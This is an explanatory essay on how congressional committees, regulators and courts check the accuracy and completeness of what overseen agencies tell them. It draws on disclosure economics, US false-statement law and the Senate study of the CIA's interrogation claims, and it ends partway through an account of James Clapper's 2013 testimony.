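# How legislative and regulatory overseers verify what they are told by the bodies they oversee

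## Who oversees whom, and in what forms are overseers told things?

An overseer is a committee, regulator, inspector or court with a legal duty to supervise another body, such as an agency or company. A parliamentary committee oversees a ministry, for example, and an aviation regulator oversees airlines. Overseers get most of what they know from the bodies they supervise, so they must decide how far to believe what they are told.

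When the first US Congress created the Treasury in 1789, it required the Secretary to report to either chamber "in person or in writing" (Garvey and Sheffner, 2021, *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*). The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which first wrote oversight explicitly into US law, directed committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over agencies by studying the reports and data that those same agencies submitted. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) quotes that wording and says many observers would now find it too narrow.

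### Why overseers know less

The gap is partly in staffing and partly in expertise. The US executive branch has millions of employees and contractors, while a congressional committee may have a few dozen staff. Ban and Hill (2025) write in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* that members of Congress know less about policy than the agencies do and have a harder time getting information. They quote Woodrow Wilson, who complained in 1885, before he became president, that committees "may command, but they cannot superintend the execution of their commands".

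Intelligence is an extreme case. Zegart reports in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that only two of the 535 members of the 111th Congress (2009–2011) had ever worked for an intelligence agency. By contrast, a third or more of the members of the armed services committees have typically had military experience. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee.

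An overseer who does not know that something exists cannot ask for it. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) quotes Senator Mike DeWine as saying that intelligence officials "answer your questions, but you have to ask the right questions". Some overseers have preferred not to know. *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (Johnson, 2003) recounts that when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, tried in 1973 to give Senator John Stennis a full account of operations abroad, Stennis stopped him: "Just go ahead and do it, but I don't want to know!"

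Scholars disagree about how much harm the gap does. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that experts will systematically mislead legislators, and that delegating a power therefore amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that oversight is enough to curb the problem. Neither assumption seems safe as a general rule, and which one is closer to the truth in a given case depends a good deal on whether the overseer has any way to check what it is told.

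### The kinds of overseer

In the United States, the main legislative overseers are congressional committees. They hold hearings, shape budgets and can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. These powers belong to committees, not to individual members. A member who does not chair a committee can ask officials to cooperate voluntarily but cannot open an official investigation, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024) explains.

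Congress also has its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines how agencies spend money and run programmes. Since 1990 GAO has kept a public list of government operations at high risk of waste, fraud or mismanagement. Its auditors have skills that most members of Congress lack, but agencies have not always welcomed them. *The Agency and the Hill*, Snider's history of the CIA's dealings with Congress, records disputes over GAO audits of the CIA in 1959–62, 1984 and 1987–88.

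Inspectors general do similar work from inside an agency. They audit and investigate it, and report both to its head and to Congress. They are much closer to the records than a committee is, but also closer to the people they investigate. Congress created a statutory inspector general for the CIA in 1989.

Sector regulators mostly supervise private companies, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and pollution. Unlike a committee, a regulator can often refuse or withdraw a licence, but it still relies heavily on the companies' own measurements. A factory with a permit to discharge waste into an American river, for example, ordinarily samples its own wastewater and sends the results to the regulator.

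Some courts with oversight duties hear only one side, whereas a judge normally learns the facts from two opposing parties, each with a motive to expose errors in the other's account. In 1978 Congress established the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to review the executive's requests for national security wiretaps. The person the government wants to wiretap does not know about the request, so the judge ordinarily hears from the government alone.

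### The forms in which information arrives

Public hearings are the visible part of oversight, but probably not the largest part. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, reports that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. According to Johnson, when the political scientist Joel Aberbach ranked methods of oversight by frequency in 1990, the most common was committee staff talking to agency personnel, followed by evaluations by support agencies such as GAO, and then hearings.

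The form of a communication determines what anyone can check afterwards. The table shows ordinary US practice, though some laws and committee rules differ from it.

| Form | Record | Who may see it | Oath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open testimony | Full transcript, often video | Anyone | If the committee chooses |
| Closed briefing | Often only the notes of those present | Members and staff in the room | Rarely |
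| Notification | The written notice, or notes of an oral one | The committees or leaders whom the law specifies | No |
| Periodic report | The document | Often the public, sometimes with a secret annex | Usually not, though an official may have to sign or certify it |
| Answer to a letter | The letter | The recipient, who can often publish it | No |
| Self-reported incident | An entry in the regulator's files | The regulator, and in some sectors the public | Usually not |

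A briefing is an oral account, often given in private and without a full record. If two people later disagree about what an official told them, handwritten notes may be the only evidence. A closed hearing is also private, but a stenographer normally makes a transcript, which is kept secret. Grossman and Simon point out that members of the intelligence committees cannot discuss even unclassified committee information in public without the committee's approval. An outsider who knows better therefore has no chance to contradict what the members heard.

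False statements to Congress can bring criminal penalties even without an oath, but an oath at least makes clear how seriously the speaker should take the question. In the mid-1980s, staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign policy, met leaders of both intelligence committees face to face. They denied rumours that they were running a secret organisation to carry out covert actions outside the intelligence agencies. The rumours were true, and the scandal became known as the Iran-contra affair. Johnson concludes from it that overseers should put suspects under oath and, even then, double-check what they say.

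A notification is a legally required notice that something is happening or has happened. The body giving it need not ask for consent. The standard American example is covert action, or secret operations to influence events abroad. A 1974 law required the executive to tell Congress about these operations in a timely manner. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 required advance notice except in emergencies, when the president still had to inform eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. According to Johnson, the amount of detail that came with the notice has depended on how insistently individual members demanded it.

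Periodic reports are typically due once or twice a year, while others are due only after a particular event. The figures in these reports depend on how thoroughly the agency looked, even though they make a written report seem more reliable than a briefing. Ban and Hill, for example, studied the share of federal payments that were improper, meaning that agencies should not have made them or made them in the wrong amount. Agencies estimate this share by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments. Improper payments totaled an estimated $247 billion in fiscal year 2022.

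Improper payments are convenient to study because everyone in Congress opposes them. The average rate across all the audited programmes was 4.0% in 2005 and 5.9% in 2021. When an official testified about improper payments at a hearing, the agency's reported rate rose that year, then tended to fall slightly in later years. Ban and Hill judge from the transcripts that the rate rose in the hearing year probably because officials had begun to search harder and found existing errors. If so, an overseer would have been wrong to read the rise as worse performance, since it reflected better checking.

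The sender's position limits how forthcoming the answer to a letter will be. In May 2006 Peter Hoekstra, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote to President Bush to complain that the administration had not disclosed programmes to Congress, and the administration arranged a meeting with the CIA's director. Grossman and Simon record that Henry Waxman, a Democrat in the House minority, got a response to his questions about intelligence on African uranium only after the Republican majority sent its own letter.

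Incident self-reports, in which an operator tells its regulator that something has gone wrong, occur mainly in regulated industry. Some regulators promise confidentiality or leniency to operators that report, because one that expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. The regulator learns more as a result, but confidentiality keeps the information from the public, which might have added what it knew.

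### Police patrols and fire alarms

Overseers also have to decide when to look for violations. The standard terms for this come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). In "police patrol" oversight, such as annual budget hearings, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative, hoping to find violations and discourage others. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine what agencies do, complain about it and seek a remedy, and then responds to the complaints. In 2014, for instance, news outlets and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while on waiting lists for care, and Congress investigated and legislated.

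McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators who want re-election have good reason to prefer alarms to patrols, in reply to the many observers who had taken the shortage of patrols as a sign that Congress was neglecting its duty. A patrol uses scarce time on agency decisions that mostly turn out to be fine, and voters give little credit for that. Because it only samples decisions, it can also miss the violation that hurts somebody. With alarms, the people affected do the watching at their own expense, and legislators hear about the problems that constituents care about enough to report. Alarms can be useful even when nobody complains, because officials who expect a complaint may behave better in the first place, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in their summary of the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*.

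This kind of oversight depends on outsiders, whom Cameron and Gordon call sentinels and who have interests of their own. A person whom an agency wrongly refuses a benefit will protest, but a person who wrongly receives one will not, so overseers get no complaints about errors in the recipient's favor. A sentinel with extreme views may complain so often that the overseer stops listening. Bellodi's *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* uses 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules to show that members of Congress respond to some alarms and not to others.

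Secret activities raise a worse difficulty, because there may be no sentinels at all. Graham called intelligence "a black box", without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of the federal government. He contrasted this with the Walter Reed military hospital, whose failings Congress learned about from reporters at *The Washington Post* rather than from the departments responsible. In intelligence, the alarm usually has to come from a leak. Congress and the public began debating the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails after *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005, and Grossman and Simon conclude that Congress had depended on whistleblowers inside the agency to reach that point.

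Accounts differ on whether overseers of secret work make up for this with patrols. Johnson holds that patrolling was the norm for the intelligence committees from 1975 to 2003, with alarms prompting only about three years' worth of intense investigation. Grossman and Simon think the committees remained largely reactive. Johnson's tally measures elapsed time, and he concedes that only a few motivated members did the patrolling, so it is weak evidence of how much they examined. Zegart's counts of hearings suggest that they examined little. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, open and closed together, against 104 for the Foreign Affairs Committee. She acknowledges that these counts leave out telephone calls and other informal contact, but the difference is large.

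Even overseers who patrol a secret field diligently do so mostly by asking the overseen body questions. They still have to find out whether the answers are true and complete.

### Verification, correctness and completeness

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the body making the claim does not control. Suppose a water company has five pipes that can spill untreated sewage into a river, and it must by law declare every spill. At the end of the year it declares twelve spills, all from the first two pipes, and gives the date and duration of each.

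If the regulator has its own sensors in the river below those first two pipes, it can verify the list by comparing it with the sensor readings. Telephoning the company to ask whether the list is right would not verify it, because the company would only be repeating its claim.

The sensor readings agree with the company's figures for eleven of the twelve spills. The company declared that the twelfth lasted two hours, but the sensors recorded nine, so the declaration fails on correctness, which is whether what the company declared is true. The sensors also picked up three surges of sewage from the same two pipes on days missing from the list, so the declaration is also incomplete. Completeness is whether the company declared everything it should have.

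Completeness is usually harder to test than correctness. Each entry on the list gives a place and time, so the regulator can check correctness by working down the page. To find an omitted spill, the regulator has to search the days when the company reported no spills, and it needs instruments in the right places. If every reading had matched the list, the regulator could have trusted the twelve entries and concluded that the first two pipes had no other spills, but for the remaining three pipes it would still have had only the company's word.

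## How much does a briefing or report prove?

An overseer with nothing but the overseen body's word still has some evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the overseer would have been to hear the same words if they were untrue. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this: it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a belief, the overseer states it as odds and multiplies:

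odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a committee thinks a programme is 80% likely to be sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that the managers of a sound programme always give a reassuring briefing, and the managers of an unsound one do so 90% of the time, because they either do not know about the trouble or would rather not mention it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, so a reassuring briefing raises the odds to about 4.4 to 1. The committee's confidence rises from 80% to about 82%.

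Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such programmes, 80 are sound, and the committee hears a reassurance about each of them. The other 20 are unsound, but it hears one about 18 of them too. Of the 98 reassurances it hears, 80 are true.

Now suppose the committee checks what it hears against the programme's records, and the managers of an unsound programme can give a reassurance that passes the check only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 5, so the odds rise to 20 to 1 and confidence to about 95%, even if the official uses exactly the same words as in the unchecked case.

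| Confidence before | After an unchecked reassurance (ratio 1.11) | After a checked one (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 56% |
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 82% | 95% |

When ten officials give a committee the same unchecked reassurance, the last nine add almost nothing if all ten are working from the same internal summary. If the reassurances were independent, together they would raise the committee's confidence from 80% to 92%.

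The 90% figure is the weak point, because nobody can look it up. The overseer has to estimate how often an unsound programme would lead to a reassuring briefing, and that depends on what the speaker wants, what they can hide and what happens to them if they are caught.

### When talk costs nothing

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something different.

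For example, suppose an agency needs between nothing and $100 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the agency knows the figure. The committee wants to grant exactly what the agency needs, but the agency wants $10 million more than that. The committee can't rely on the agency to report an exact figure. If it took such figures at face value, an agency that needed $50 million would ask for $60 million, and a committee that understood this would stop taking them at face value.

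A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the agency can say only "low" or "high", and the committee grants $15 million for "low" and $65 million for "high". An agency that needs $29 million would like $39 million, which is closer to $15 million than to $65 million, so it has no reason to exaggerate. An agency that needs $31 million would like $41 million, which is closer to $65 million, so it says "high". The dividing line is $30 million, and each grant is the middle of its band, which is the committee's best guess. If the agency wanted only $5 million more than it needed, three bands would be possible. If it wanted at least $25 million more, nothing it said would help the committee.

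Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in their model always takes this banded form. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that the listener does better when the two sides' interests are closer. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if both sides want the same thing, and talk is useless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

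An official whose interests differ somewhat from the committee's may therefore be unable to credibly convey anything more precise than "broadly on track", so a vague briefing is not necessarily a sign of incompetence or a cover-up. The model assumes that the committee knows how large the agency's bias is, but real committees often have to guess.

### When silence gives the answer away

Many statements to overseers, such as an agency's claim that it has a passing test certificate, are easier to check than a budget request. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. At the verifiable end, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, and the theory is far more hopeful about how much an overseer can learn.

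Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses a box of apples to explain why. The box can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, and the buyers know that he knows. He may say "at least six" only if that is true. Buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Once buyers reason this way, a seller can do no better than state the true number.

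Economists call this "unravelling". Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose first. That lowers the average fullness among the boxes of those who stay quiet, which gives sellers with the next-fullest boxes a reason to disclose, and the process repeats. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result without relying on competition between sellers, and gives a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. Milgrom concludes that the regulator should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the firm withholds is very unfavourable.

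Milgrom also considered a listener who can take in only some of the facts, as is normal for a committee with limited time. The speaker then presents as many of the most favourable facts as the listener can take in. A sensible listener assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item presented. If an agency shows a committee its five best sites out of fifty, the committee can infer that the other forty-five are no better than the fifth-best, but it learns little about how bad they are.

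Unravelling depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not hurt the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast exists. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, generalise the point. They prove that when only the speaker knows whether he is informed, full disclosure is never an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning), because a speaker with bad news can pass for one who has no news.

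Suppose again that 80 of 100 programmes are sound. A test would show which ones, but only 60% of each group, sound and unsound, have run it. Managers with a good result publish it, and managers with a bad one claim that they never ran the test. That leaves 52 silent programmes. Of these, 40 have no result, including 32 that are sound, and the other 12 have a bad result. Silence therefore lowers the committee's confidence that a programme is sound from 80% to about 62%. If 95% of programmes had run the test, silence would lower it to about 17%, and if all of them had, to zero. A law that requires an agency to run a test and keep the result makes the agency's silence much stronger evidence that the programme is unsound.

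A witness who says "I don't recall" can exploit the same uncertainty. In the spring of 2007 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, testified under oath to the Senate about his dismissal of federal prosecutors. Hummel and colleagues recount that he said 64 times in a four-hour hearing that he could not remember. This baffled senators from his own party, because he was known for his superb memory. Feigned ignorance is no defence against perjury, but somebody first has to prove that the witness remembered. Gonzales eventually lost his job over the affair, so his listeners evidently did not simply believe his answers.

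### Do people actually read silence as bad news?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory under conditions that should have favoured it. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A receiver, who knew that the sender had seen the number, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. In theory, senders should have revealed every number above 1, and receivers should have guessed 1 when the sender said nothing.

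Senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were too trusting. Both their guesses after a sender stayed silent and the beliefs they reported were higher than the senders' behaviour justified, so senders gained by withholding.

Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. This is worrying for oversight, because a committee seldom learns what an agency left out, and when it does, it may be years later. Laboratory players are not experienced investigators, and a committee's staff may well be more suspicious. But the players had a much easier problem, because they knew that the information existed and that it was a single number.

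### Which claims to check

Checking takes staff and time, so an overseer has to choose what to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this choice in a financial setting, where only one party can observe its income unless somebody pays for an audit. Townsend found that the best fixed rule is to demand a set payment and audit only when the party reports an income too low to make it. Those are the reports the party has a reason to fake. The arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, where the lender looks into the borrower's books only at bankruptcy.

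Officials usually have more reason to fake a reassurance than an admission of failure. An official who admits to a failure may be understating it but is unlikely to have invented it. But reassurances are also most of what overseers hear, 98 out of 100 in the example above, so checking every one would take almost as much work as checking everything. Townsend showed that checking at random can do better than any fixed rule, though his model assumes that an audit always uncovers the truth.

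Random checks make the unchecked claims more credible only if fear of a check changes what officials are willing to say. Suppose the committee picks half of its 98 reassurances at random and exposes every false one among them. It would expect to find nine and to leave another nine in the unchecked half, so its confidence in each unchecked claim would still be 82%.

A speaker who weighs costs against gains will refrain from lying when

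chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

Suppose a contractor can gain $2 million by certifying equipment it knows is faulty, and the fine is $10 million. To deter this, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. If inspectors examine one certificate in four, always spot a false one and always collect the fine, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, which is more than the contractor would gain. Contractors then stop lying, so the certificates that nobody examined become trustworthy too.

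Each of those steps can often fail, however. If inspectors examine a quarter of the certificates and notice half of the false ones among them, and prosecutors win a fine in a fifth of the cases inspectors notice, the chance of punishment is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.5%. The expected penalty falls to $250,000. To deter the same lie, the fine would have to exceed $80 million, which the contractor may not have. The condition also treats the contractor as one calculating person. An employee who signs a false certificate may be trying to keep a job, and may care much more about prison than about the company's fine.

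### What US law punishes

Three groups of federal crimes apply to people who mislead Congress. The broadest is section 1001 of the criminal code, which covers false statements, false documents and the concealment of facts "by any trick, scheme, or device". According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), prosecutors must prove that the speaker acted knowingly and willfully, though deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it. They must also prove that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could have influenced the body that heard it, whether or not it did. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, whether or not the speaker was under oath.

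The section is narrower for Congress than for executive agencies. It covers administrative matters, including documents that a law or rule requires someone to submit to Congress, and investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee or another congressional body. It therefore seems to cover a false figure in a compulsory annual report, but it may not cover a false reassurance to a single member who asks out of curiosity.

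Perjury also requires a willful and material falsehood and carries the same five-year maximum, but the statement must be made under oath. According to the Department of Justice's *Perjury*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, Congress acted in 1970 to make some perjury cases easier to prove, but only for statements to federal courts and grand juries. Testimony to congressional committees still falls under the older statute, whose stricter rule of proof traditionally requires two witnesses.

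Obstruction covers interference with an inquiry. The Congressional Research Service's *Obstruction of Congress* (2010) lists tampering with witnesses, retaliating against them and destroying evidence. It also covers section 1505, which protects congressional proceedings directly and applies to anyone who "corruptly" obstructs an inquiry already under way in a committee. After an appeals court refused to apply the section to lies told to Congress, Congress amended the law in 1996 so that "corruptly" includes making a misleading statement or withholding information with an improper purpose.

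Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare, according to *Submitting a False Statement to Congress*, by the law firm Holland & Knight. The two prominent prosecutions it cites both failed. A jury acquitted a former professional athlete in 2012. A former national security adviser was convicted in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. When prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, in September 2025, *False-Statement Case Puts Comey In Rare Company* (Bantz, 2025) described the officials who had faced such charges over several decades as a "relatively short list".

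Part of the reason is that Congress cannot bring charges itself. The separation of powers bars it from directly enforcing federal law, according to an analysis by Congress's researchers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. A committee can refer a case to the Justice Department, but the department belongs to the same executive branch as the agencies the committee oversees. An administration has little reason to prosecute an official for defending its programmes.

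An administration may have more reason to pursue its opponents. A court dismissed the Comey case. Federal prosecutors also investigated Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, over his testimony about the renovation of its headquarters. *Catch-1001*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, reports that a judge quashed the investigation's subpoenas in March 2026 after finding no reason to suspect Powell of lying except that he had testified. *The Risky Fifth*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in July 2026 the House Judiciary Committee referred Jack Smith, a former special prosecutor, to the Justice Department over a single passage in an hours-long deposition.

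Cases like these could weaken deterrence even though they make punishment more common. Deterrence depends on how much lying raises a witness's risk of prosecution. If a liar has a 5% chance of facing prosecution and an honest witness has a 4% chance, the lie adds only one percentage point. Nervous witnesses can also stop talking. Crowell & Moring note that a federal appeals court confirmed in July 2026 that witnesses in congressional investigations may invoke the right against self-incrimination, though they still have to appear. A committee can infer less from a witness's silence when the witness fears prosecution either way than when only the truth could hurt them.

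### Lies, misleading truths, omissions and errors

An overseer can be misled without anybody lying. Suppose a programme failed three of its forty safety tests, all early in the year, and a committee investigating it asks about them.

| Kind of inaccuracy | Example | Which penalties can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "We had no failures this year." | Section 1001; perjury if under oath; obstruction if the purpose was improper |
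| Literally true but misleading statement | "We have passed every test since June." | Usually not perjury; obstruction if the purpose was improper; possibly section 1001, as concealment |
| Omission | A report describes the 37 passes and leaves out the failures | Section 1001 if the law imposed a duty to disclose them; obstruction if the purpose was improper |
| Honest error | "We had no failures," from an official whose staff never mentioned them | None of the three |

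The leading case on answers that are true but misleading is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva, which his answer hid. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means it to mislead, because the questioner can always ask a follow-up. It is reasonable to expect that of a lawyer who has the bank records, but it is harder for a committee member who has five minutes and no records.

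Omissions are hard to punish for a different reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors who charge concealment under section 1001 must prove that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact, although the section does not mention one. A committee that wants omissions to be punishable therefore does better to rely on a specific reporting requirement, such as "list every failed test", than on a general expectation of candour.

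These penalties do not apply to an official who is honestly mistaken. He believes what he is saying and would say it under oath, so he shows no signs of deceit. An official who suspected the failures and deliberately avoided asking about them can be penalized, because section 1001 treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but deliberate ignorance is hard to prove.

The likelihood ratio is the same whichever of the four produced a false reassurance. Suppose the 90% in the opening example consists of 30 points of lies, 25 of misleading truths, 20 of omissions and 15 of honest errors. If a law frightened every would-be liar into admitting the problem, the total would fall to 60%, and the committee's confidence after a reassurance would be 87%, compared with the 95% it could reach by checking. The committee's confidence would be lower than 87% if some of the liars switched to careful phrasing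 instead.

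## What was found when official accounts were checked against the records?

Overseers rarely get to compare an agency's files with what its officials said at the time. Two American investigations did this in unusual depth. Senate staff checked the CIA's claims about interrogations in its secret prisons, and the Justice Department's inspector general checked what the FBI had told a surveillance court.

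### The CIA's claims about interrogation

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad. It subjected some detainees to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques", such as waterboarding, slamming them against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. The agency told the White House, the Justice Department and Congress that these techniques saved lives by producing intelligence it could not have obtained otherwise.

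The Senate Intelligence Committee first looked into the CIA's detention and interrogation programme in December 2007, after the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. In March 2009 it voted 14–1 to study the whole programme. By late 2012 a small group of staff had gone through more than six million pages of cables, emails, memoranda and interview transcripts. The CIA insisted that they work in a building it leased, away from the committee's offices. The resulting report, *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), runs to more than 6,700 pages, but the committee published only the findings and a summary of about 500 pages.

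The staff picked 20 CIA documents from 2003 to 2009 to test whether the techniques had worked as well as the CIA claimed. They included briefings for the president and vice president, memoranda for Justice Department lawyers and the CIA director's testimony to the committee. The documents relied heavily on examples of foiled plots and captured terrorists, and the staff identified the eight that came up most often. One, a plot against Heathrow Airport and the Canary Wharf business district in London, appeared in all 20 documents, and six others appeared in 17 or 18.

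The staff then looked for each example in the CIA's own cables. The CIA's claim held up only if a detainee had given the information during or after the use of the techniques, the information was unavailable from any other source, and it had led to the capture or the foiled plot. The committee examined 20 examples and found every one "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, nothing the detainee said had any connection with the success. In the others, the government already had the information from another source, or the detainee had given it before the techniques began.

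Every briefing came from the same agency, so repeating an example did not corroborate it, though an official who heard it many times might have thought it was well established.

### One claim traced: Jose Padilla

The CIA linked Jose Padilla, an American citizen, to two plots, one to set off a radioactive "dirty bomb" and one to blow up tall buildings with natural gas. His capture appeared in 17 of the 20 documents. According to The Daily Herald's *Competing claims of torture effectiveness*, the CIA for years cited his capture as a prime example of what the agency had learned "after applying interrogation techniques".

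The records show a different order of events. In April 2002 a foreign government warned the CIA about Padilla. Eight days later Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first detainee, described the plot to FBI agents, who were questioning him by building rapport. The authorities arrested Padilla in May, but the Justice Department did not approve the CIA's interrogation techniques until August 1. The committee therefore concluded that the techniques had "played no role" in identifying Padilla.

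The dirty bomb plot was also less alarming than it sounded. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *The CIA's Claims and What the Committee Found* reports that Padilla's idea came from a satirical internet article and involved swinging a bucket of uranium over one's head for 45 minutes. According to a CIA email, this "would definitely not result in a nuclear explosive device".

Six Republican members of the committee disputed the conclusion in *Minority Views* (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They accepted that Abu Zubaydah spoke to the FBI on the night of April 20–21. But they found cables showing that he had gone without sleep for 126.5 of the 136 hours before and around that interrogation, while FBI agents and CIA officers questioned him in shifts. The Justice Department later listed sleep deprivation of more than 48 hours among the enhanced techniques. The six members therefore concluded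 that he gave the information about Padilla during enhanced interrogation.

The two sides agree on the dates but disagree about whether a technique counts if the CIA used it before anyone had approved it. If it does, the CIA was right about the order of events, but it was using the technique more than three months before it had legal approval. The foreign government's warning still makes it doubtful that the information was "otherwise unavailable", though how doubtful depends on how much the warning contained.

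### Other inaccuracies

The CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee, and later the public, that it had held fewer than 100 people and used enhanced interrogation techniques on less than a third of them. The committee counted at least 119 detainees in the records and found that the techniques had been used on at least 39 of them. The proportion was about right, but both numbers were too low. The CIA had never compiled a complete list of its detainees, so some of the officials who gave these figures may have believed them. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own legal standard for detention.

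Officials also said that interrogators started with an "open, non-threatening approach" and moved to harsher methods only when they had to. According to the cables, interrogators usually began using the harsher methods as soon as a detainee arrived.

Others besides Congress accepted the CIA's account. Justice Department lawyers wrote opinions in 2005 and 2007 that found the techniques legal partly on the grounds that they produced intelligence that was otherwise unavailable, a claim the department did nothing to verify. The CIA's inspector general did investigate, but CIA staff gave him inaccurate information too. Some of it went into his 2004 review and was still uncorrected ten years later. In 2005 the CIA asked two outsiders to assess the programme. One of them called it a "great success" but admitted relying heavily on what the staff running it were willing to provide. A senator who heard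 that the department, the inspector general and an outside reviewer had all looked at the programme could easily have mistaken this for three independent confirmations.

Some CIA officers noticed false statements and pointed them out, but the agency did not correct them.

The six million pages available to the staff were an incomplete record. One of the CIA's main prisons kept almost no detailed records in 2002, and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. Checking against records can only reveal what somebody wrote down, so the true number of detainees may be higher than 119.

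### The replies

In June 2013 the CIA sent the committee a long response to a draft of the study. The agency's director, John Brennan, admitted that it had made mistakes. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014), he denied that it had "systematically and intentionally misled" anyone, and the agency maintained that it had portrayed the programme's overall value accurately. ABC News quotes him as saying that interrogations of detainees who had undergone the techniques helped foil attacks and save lives.

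In a statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report says CIA torture methods yielded no useful intelligence* (2014), the CIA said it was "impossible to know in hindsight" whether it could have got the same information by other means. This may well be true, but it undermines what the CIA had told overseers for years, since the CIA would not have known then either. As late as February 2009, it told its own incoming director that most, if not all, of the timely intelligence from detainees "would not have been discovered or reported by other means". Zenko, in *CIA's Torture Report Response*, notes that the CIA also conceded it had never comprehensively analysed whether the techniques worked.

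Chambliss and other Republican senators reviewed 17 of the 20 examples themselves. They agreed that the CIA had made some inaccurate claims, but they thought many of the study's corrections were also wrong. For instance, the study reported no record of Abu Zubaydah giving information on the whereabouts of Ramzi bin al-Shibh, another al-Qaeda operative. The senators found that Abu Zubaydah had placed bin al-Shibh in Kandahar, Afghanistan, in late 2001, and had said enough for interrogators to conclude that bin al-Shibh was later in Karachi, where Pakistani forces captured him.

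They also objected that the study gave the CIA no credit when a detainee merely confirmed or clarified information it already had. Confirmation is valuable in intelligence work, so this is a reasonable complaint about the study's broader finding that the techniques were ineffective. It is a weaker defense of what the CIA told its overseers, because the CIA had said the information was new.

The Republicans' most serious objection to the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogations was that the staff had interviewed nobody. In her foreword to the study, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, blames a criminal investigation into the interrogations. It put potential witnesses in legal jeopardy, and the CIA would not compel them to appear. The staff instead used interviews that the CIA's inspector general and oral history programme had already conducted. The Republicans had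 pulled out of the study in 2009 because of the same investigation. They point out that it closed in August 2012, more than three months before the committee voted 9–6 to adopt the study and two years before publication. Feinstein answers that the research was finished by the time the investigation closed.

The missing interviews matter more for some findings than for others. A cable written at the time is better evidence than anyone's memory ten years later of whether Abu Zubaydah named a plot before or after a particular date. But cables often contain little evidence of what a briefer knew or intended. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that the CIA's claims were inaccurate than that the people making them were lying.

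### An answer the questioner knew to be false

Sometimes an overseer has already checked the facts but cannot use what it found. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

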